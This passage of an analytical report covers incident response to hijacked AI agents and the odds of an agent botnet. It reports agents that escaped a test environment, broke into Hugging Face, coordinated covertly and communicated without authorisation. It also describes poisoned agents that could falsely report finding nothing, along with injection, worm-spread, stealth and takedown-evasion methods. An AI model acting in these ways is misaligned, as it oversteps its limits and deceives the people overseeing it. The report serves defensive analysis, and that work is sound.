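| Deleting only the poisoned source | Wang and colleagues tested it; agents that had saved the rule usually still followed it |
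| Filtering out planted text | Xie and colleagues tested four filters; all of them missed most planted texts |
| Changing the model | Yang and colleagues tested it; the effect depended on the memory system, and the text stayed in memory |
| Drills for responders | Recommended by CoSAI, which gives no results |

The experiments tested separate steps on small numbers of agents, so they do not show whether a real firm could carry out all the steps, in the right order, across 60 agents at once.

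Drills could help a firm find out whether it can identify every agent affected by an attack. CoSAI recommends quarterly exercises in which staff talk through an attack, as well as practical ones in which they analyse logs, contain an attack and restore systems under time pressure. A firm could also place a harmless marked document in a shared folder, let 60 agents read it and measure how long staff take to identify them all. If staff find only 54, the firm learns how incomplete its logs are before an attacker exploits the gap.

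### Should agents help with the response?

Sixty agents that each take a turn every half hour would produce 8,640 turns in three days. A person spending one minute on each turn would need 144 hours to read them all, so responders may be tempted to use AI. CoSAI suggests using it to gather and summarise evidence and to help draft reports.

CoSAI also warns that attackers can target AI tools used in investigations, and recommends running those tools in isolated environments. A hijacked agent's logs contain the attacker's instructions, so an investigating agent that reads them could be hijacked too, or could obey an instruction to report that it found nothing.

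Ordinary search software can look for the document's identifier or an exact phrase without following any instructions in the text. Investigators could use it to find the 60 agents and reserve a language model for harder work, such as recognising reworded copies of the planted text. To limit the risk from that model following the planted instructions, they could give it no tools or credentials and check a sample of its answers by hand.

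The six agencies suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy before the first one carries them out. This may catch mistakes, but it offers less protection if both agents read the same poisoned text and run on the same model.

### Who acts when the evidence is split?

If the agents run on a vendor's servers, no single party can see the whole attack. The deployer knows what its agents were supposed to do. The vendor may hold their memories and action logs, while the model provider may have the prompts and replies.

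The parties involved in an incident may each have a reason to think someone else is responsible. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* describes a model provider that blames the configuration, a cloud company that blames its customer and an application team that blames the model.

CoSAI's incident framework makes providers responsible for the model's robustness, the infrastructure and standard safeguards. Deployers are responsible for the text that reaches the agent, for filtering within their applications and for detecting incidents. This division is reasonable before an attack but leaves gaps once one begins. For example, a deployer cannot investigate a planted memory that only the provider can read.

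Nelson and colleagues recommend settling such questions in a contract, including who may act on the organisation's behalf and what information each side must share. For agents, the contract could specify how quickly the vendor must pause an agent and hand over a copy of its memory. It should specify how long each company keeps its records. If the model provider deletes prompts after 30 days, it cannot supply the prompts from an attack the deployer discovers 45 days later.

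The deployer should usually act first, because it can recognise a wrong payment and revoke many of the credentials on its own. Meanwhile, the vendor can preserve the agents' memories. Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider can sometimes use one customer's incident to protect others. A model provider could do this by searching for the same planted instruction elsewhere, if its customer agreements allow it.

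### Telling those affected

The firm may have to inform the supplier that did not receive its payment, the customers whose data the agents sent out and the employees whose files they read. Logs also reduce this work by helping the firm rule out agents. If each agent handles the records of 50 different customers, narrowing the incident to 60 of the 2,000 agents would leave the firm with 3,000 customers to consider instead of 100,000.

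Legal duties depend on the jurisdiction, the industry and the kind of data. CoSAI lists breach notification laws in all 50 US states, separate American rules for health and financial data, and several European laws. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A firm that only uses an agent to process expenses might have no duty under that article, but could still have to report a leak of personal data under other laws.

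Reporting to other defenders is mostly voluntary. In August 2026, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Participating companies would have to disclose certain incidents involving agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* reports that the scheme would also cover near misses and that the Linux Foundation had asked for comments on the draft.

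An exchange of attack information between firms could be especially useful when agents are hijacked, because a firm that finds a planted instruction could warn others to search for the same text. But the evidence is often mixed in with private emails and documents, which the firm would have to remove before sharing it. CoSAI says this extra work already discourages organisations from sharing what they know about attacks.

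## Could hijacked agents form an internet-wide botnet?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the AI industry should slow down. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, quotes his worry that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". Amodei thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. That period runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to check his warning. He also claimed only that agents might become able to do this, which is weaker than a forecast that they will.

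### The warning and the incident behind it

An incident in June and July 2026 prompted the warning. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left the environment meant to contain them and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the hack among themselves over several days.

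Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could do something similar across the internet. The agents in his scenario are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Without orders from an outside attacker, they break into other people's computers and turn them into bots.

Hijacked agents are a different problem, because a human attacker takes over other people's agents and uses them as the bots. A company can switch off its own misbehaving agents, unless they have copied themselves elsewhere, but no single company runs all the agents that an attacker might hijack. Evidence that one kind of botnet is possible may therefore be only weak evidence that the other is.

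TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, soon agreed with Amodei about slowing down. Altman did not mention a botnet in the post that Franzen quotes, so his support for a slower pace does not show that he agrees with Amodei about this particular danger.

The blogger Rod Trent argues in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that warnings of catastrophe serve as marketing for Anthropic. His argument is a reason to seek evidence from people with no stake in the company, but a warning that benefits the company can still be correct.

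### Six premises

Amodei did not set out an argument about hijacked agents, but the case for a very large botnet of them needs six premises:

1. An attacker can reach many agents through one weakness.
2. The agents stay compromised.
3. They obey the attacker's orders.
4. Their deployers and the companies involved don't notice.
5. Takedowns fail.
6. The attacker gains more than the botnet costs to run.

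Each of the six premises can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, a controller who recruits new agents very quickly can maintain a botnet despite losing them quickly. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, all six would hold only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶), but this calculation is too simple because it ignores these tradeoffs.

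### Reaching many agents through one weakness

*Beware of Agentic Botnets*, which Spira and colleagues released in July 2026, provides the best evidence of how many agents one attack could reach. Language models tend to make the same mistakes when they look up popular software, so an attacker could reach many strangers' agents by placing one malicious item where those mistakes lead. The attack succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials on coding tools and in 40% to 100% of trials on personal assistants.

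Each of these percentages comes from only 10 or 20 trials, so the margin of error is wide. An attack with a true success rate of 74% would still succeed in all of its first ten trials about 5% of the time. The differences between products are therefore less certain than the general finding that the attack often works.

Spira and colleagues did not build a botnet. They published only harmless material online and added the malicious part only on their own machines. Their results show how agents behaved in a laboratory, but cannot show how many strangers' agents an attacker would have hijacked or how long the attacker would have kept control of them.

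The researchers also did not test whether the platforms that host such items would have caught a malicious one. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons, told them that its automated checks block malicious releases. Spira and colleagues doubt this is enough, because other researchers have easily bypassed such checks and one study found 824 malicious add-ons on ClawHub.

Most of the companies told about the weakness did not accept responsibility for fixing it. GitHub attributed it to the behaviour of models and agents, Anthropic pointed to other companies' applications, and the OpenClaw project considered it out of scope because a user has to install the malicious add-on. Google did file a bug report with its product team. If no company takes responsibility for a weakness, it may stay exploitable for a long time. But agents made far fewer of these mistakes when they ran a search first,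 so the vendor of a popular agent could protect most of its users with one update.

Infections that spread from agent to agent could reach even further. *AgentWorm* tested such an attack on OpenClaw in a private network. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models. A similar attack worked about as well on Hermes Agent, which different developers built, so the weakness is not limited to one product.

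The infection passed through as many as five agents in a row but weakened, mainly because the models reworded the text as they passed it on. Even with a constant, independent 63% chance of success at each step, only about 10% of five-step chains would reach the end (0.63⁵). However, an infected agent can contact many others, so a worm may keep spreading even if most of its chains break.

OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but deployers rarely turn it on. None of the public configurations the researchers examined had the controls that would have broken the infection cycle. The vendor could turn the sandbox on by default for new users, though this would limit what the agents can do.

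The number of agents also limits how large such a botnet could be. OpenClaw had just over 40,000 active installations in April 2026, according to the project's own count. An attacker who hijacked all of them would have a botnet about 3% of the size of XCPE, the network of 1.3 million television boxes.

That ceiling will probably rise quickly. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the computing hardware produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. This is an estimate of capacity, so people may run far fewer agents. Many would also run in the data centres of a few large companies, which could fix a shared weakness everywhere at once.

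### A worm that brings its own agent

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for Amodei's scenario than for hijacked agents. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop it by patching the flaws it uses. The researchers' worm contains an AI agent that examines each computer and works out how to attack it.

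They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that ran Linux, Windows or the software of smart devices. On average it found 31.3 weaknesses, gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. (The paper gives the share of machines it broke into as 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses.)

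The worm also read published security warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after its language model's training had ended. This is serious for defenders, who often take weeks or months to install a fix.

But the laboratory network was much easier to spread through than the internet. The researchers had given every machine a common weakness, and Matsuoka notes that they did not try to make the worm stealthy. He adds that defenders could still interrupt its spread by dividing up networks, isolating infected machines, revoking credentials and installing fixes. The worm took a week to reach about 20 machines, whereas Mirai reached 65,000 devices in a day, but the worm's network had only 33 machines.

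The victims in this experiment did not need their own agents because the worm supplied one, which ran on computers the attacker had taken over. The table shows how the main cases differ.

| Case | What is taken over | Who decides what it does | Where the language model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's swarm | Computers across the internet | The misaligned agents | Amodei did not specify |
| Guan and colleagues' worm | Computers on one network | The worm's own agent | On some of the victims' computers |
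| Spira and colleagues' attack | An agent, and through it a computer | The attacker, possibly through an ordinary bot | Wherever the victim's agent normally runs it |
| *AgentWorm* | Other people's agents | The attacker | Wherever the victims' agents normally run it |

### How long the agents stay hijacked

A botnet constantly loses bots as people clean, replace or switch off their machines, so its size depends on how long it keeps them as well as on how fast it gains them. Once gains and losses balance:

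steady size = recruits per day × average days held

Suppose a controller hijacks 500 agents a day and keeps each for an average of 14 days. The botnet levels off at 7,000 agents, because at that size it loses one fourteenth of them, or 500, every day. If deployers clean their agents after an average of two days instead, it levels off at 1,000, even if the controller still hijacks 500 a day.

By the same rule, a controller that kept each agent for 14 days would have to hijack about 93,000 a day to match the 1.3 million devices in XCPE, one of the largest botnets. At 500 a day, it would have to keep each agent for 2,600 days, or about seven years. XCPE could grow that large because its backdoor came preinstalled and was hard to remove.

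Nobody has published a measurement of either number for hijacked agents, and the memory experiments counted sessions or tasks, not days.

The rule assumes steady recruitment, but an attack through a popular add-on might recruit most of its agents in one wave. Suppose 20,000 agents are hijacked on one day and none afterwards, and that each has the same chance of being cleaned every day. After two weeks, about 7,400 remain hijacked if the average agent stays hijacked for 14 days, but fewer than 20 if the average is two days. A large wave could still do great damage on the first day, but it would not leave the attacker with a persistent botnet.

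Persistence matters even more when an infection spreads by itself, because each agent can infect others for as long as it stays hijacked. If each hijacked agent infects one other every five days, an agent that stays hijacked for 14 days infects 2.8 others on average, and the botnet grows. If agents stay hijacked for only two days, the average falls to 0.4 and the outbreak dies out. The botnet grows only while the average is above one, and growth slows as the worm runs out of vulnerable agents. Cleaning also has to remove the cause of the infection, or the agents may be infected again, as Mirai's devices were.

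### Obeying orders without being noticed

Spira and colleagues also provide good evidence that hijacked agents will obey an attacker at least once. After the researchers installed the malicious add-on on their test machines, the assistants sent private chats to an outside server in every trial and gave up control of the computer in 88% of trials. But each trial involved one task prepared in advance. A botnet's controller would need the agents to follow new orders for weeks, and some agents in the Agent Commander demonstration were unreliable.

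The agents in Amodei's swarm would act on their own aims, so the swarm would not need obedient bots in this sense. The agents would still have to cooperate, and the Hugging Face incident is evidence that agents can do this without a human directing them.

Large groups of agents can also escape notice for months. Franzen cites Reuters reports that OpenAI's agents used at least ten websites besides the German wiki for unauthorised communication, and that they targeted RubyGems, a widely used library of software packages, in May 2026. The RubyGems report appeared in September. No attacker had hijacked these agents, but the delay suggests that outsiders may take a long time to connect many small incidents.

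Hijacked agents that use their normal accounts and visit their usual websites would be even harder to detect in network traffic. But a botnet becomes more conspicuous as it grows. Suppose each deployer has a one-in-1,000 chance per day of noticing the hijacking and reporting it. With 100 hijacked agents, the chance that nobody reports anything on a given day is about 90%. With 7,000, the chance of a day without reports is less than 0.1%, and there would be about seven reports a day on average.

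One good report from a victim could expose the other hijacked agents, because it would tell vendors and model providers which planted instruction to search for. An internet-wide botnet would therefore work only if victims almost never noticed the hijacking or companies ignored their reports.

The two worm papers provide no evidence of how long such a botnet could stay hidden. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have concealed their worm, and AgentWorm spread through messages that people in the same chat channels could read.

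### Surviving a takedown

Botnet controllers have often recovered from takedowns, and AI agents could make takedowns harder in a new way. Guan and colleagues' worm copied its language model to infected machines with suitable graphics processors, and the other infected machines sent their prompts to those machines. The worm therefore didn't depend on an AI company that could refuse its requests or close its account, and defenders could not stop the network by removing any single point.

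That design has its own weakness, because most of the infected machines may depend on a few powerful ones. If defenders isolated those, the others would have no model to plan further attacks until the worm found another suitable computer. Ordinary bots don't have this weakness because they don't need a model.

Hijacked agents usually depend on a commercial model, whose provider can cut them off. Attackers who run their own agents can respond by switching models. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that Anthropic had seen several such attackers move to open-source models after Claude's safeguards got in their way. Attackers who control hijacked agents usually can't switch the model those agents use.

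The hardware is also concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States. A court order in one country could therefore reach much of the hardware behind a large swarm, which was never true of the television boxes and routers in ordinary botnets. The order would not affect agents that run small models at home.

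A network of hijacked agents could probably survive a poorly coordinated takedown, as many botnets have, but there is little evidence that it could survive a well-coordinated one.

### Who pays for the models?

An infected router costs its controller almost nothing to keep, but a hijacked agent needs a language model every time it acts. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told Sabin that attackers who use commercial models can be cut off, while those who use open-source models still have to pay for computing power. He said that either way, this is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet."

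Cost is becoming less of a constraint on hijacked agents. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model needed about 30 cents' worth of computing per question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

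Suppose a controller pays $1 a day to run each of 7,000 agents, or $7,000 in total. A 13-fold fall in prices would cut the daily cost of the same work to about $540. However, Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. After a year at the slower rate, the controller would still pay about $1,490 a day.

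Even that may be too optimistic for attackers. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, and Roodman and Bye call them an imperfect guide to the actual cost of AI. Breaking into a well-defended company takes many attempts, and if targets improve their defences, an attacker may need a newer, more expensive model each year.

Lee's argument also assumes that attackers pay for the model, but a hijacked agent sends its requests through the deployer's account, so the deployer gets the bill. Guan and colleagues conclude that each new infection by their worm costs the attacker nothing extra, because the worm runs its model on the victims' own hardware. Some criminals avoid paying by using models that their owners have left exposed, as with the attack agent that Poireault described.

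An attacker who wants to stay hidden can take only a little work from each agent, because the deployer pays for it. If an agent normally costs its deployer $60 a month and the attacker's work adds 5%, the bill rises by $3 and the deployer may never ask why. Across 7,000 such agents, the attacker gets $21,000 worth of model use a month. If the attacker instead kept every agent busy all day and each bill rose to $1,200, many deployers would notice or reach a spending limit.

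An attacker who hijacks an agent doesn't have to pay for the model, which removes one of the two constraints Lee describes. The other remains unless the agent runs a local model, because the model provider can still refuse the requests.

Falling prices also make hijacking less attractive as a way to get computing power. After another 13-fold fall, the $21,000 worth of model use would cost about $1,600, and a criminal might rather buy it than maintain a botnet of 7,000 unreliable agents. The agents would then be valuable mainly for what their deployers let them access, such as mailboxes, customer records and payment systems.

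It is hard to see who would profit from an internet-wide botnet of agents. Hijacked television boxes and routers already perform tasks that require many devices, such as flooding websites and relaying traffic, without language models. For theft, a few hundred agents with access to company accounts could be worth more than a million household assistants. A state that wanted disruption rather than profit might still consider such a botnet worth building.

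The cost of breaking into computers is also falling. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. An attacker who used one of these attacks to compromise 7,000 computers would have spent about 14 cents per computer. This supports the premise about gains and costs mainly for attacks on computers, because spending the same money on browser attacks would not make a hijacked agent more likely to follow the attacker's instructions.

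### Supporters and critics

The security experts Sabin interviewed disagreed partly because they had different outcomes in mind. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, said persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage. He argued they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to affect the whole world. Jack Nelson, the head of security at the software company Ivanti, thought thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption.

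Both could be right even if no one takes over the internet. Glassworm reached developers' computers through add-ons for popular programming tools, and an attack on a major supplier could spread much further. The damage would then depend on who the supplier's customers are, and the attacker might need only a few agents for a short time.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a broader fear that agents will attack banks, hospitals, utilities and cloud networks faster than human hackers could. Some of this has begun on a small scale. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), Switzerland confirmed its first five cyberattacks using AI agents in November. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. These cases support Madduluri and Nelson's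 view that agents are already dangerous, but they are not evidence that attackers can keep control of other people's agents.

Sabin also describes a worm that the security company Calif built with help from AI models. It could take over accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to each victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. One flaw in such a widely used service can give an attacker enormous reach, but this worm took over accounts rather than AI agents, and AI only helped to write it.

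The critics focused on the words "entire internet". Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, said a complete takeover would be nearly impossible and very expensive because the internet consists of many separate networks that use different technologies. Guan and colleagues' worm attacked several kinds of machine in one experiment, which weakens the objection about different technologies. The experiment does not address the expense, or show that a worm could do the same on networks whose owners were actively defending them.

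Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. It could mean controlling every connected device, and nothing in the published experiments comes close to that. It could also mean disrupting services that much of the internet relies on. Mirai did this in 2016 with at most a few hundred thousand devices, so a botnet can endanger the internet without controlling most of it.

Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that its supporters had not shown how it would become reality. Sabin likewise found few specifics in Amodei's warning, and noted that OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety classifiers for the test that led to the Hugging Face incident, which an attacker could not count on a commercial provider to do. But the incident happened, and criminals can run open models without such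 safeguards, so "far-fetched" seems too strong for swarms in general.

Notch's complaint applies more strongly to hijacked agents. Researchers have tested reach, persistence and obedience in separate experiments, mostly for short periods and on their own machines. Nobody has shown one attacker controlling even a few hundred strangers' agents for a month. If an attack recruited 500 agents a day and held each one for two weeks, the attacker would control 7,000 at a time. That would be a serious botnet, particularly if the agents could make payments. To reach millions, the attacker would need far more new victims every day, while vendors left the original weakness open and model providers failed to act on thousands of reports.
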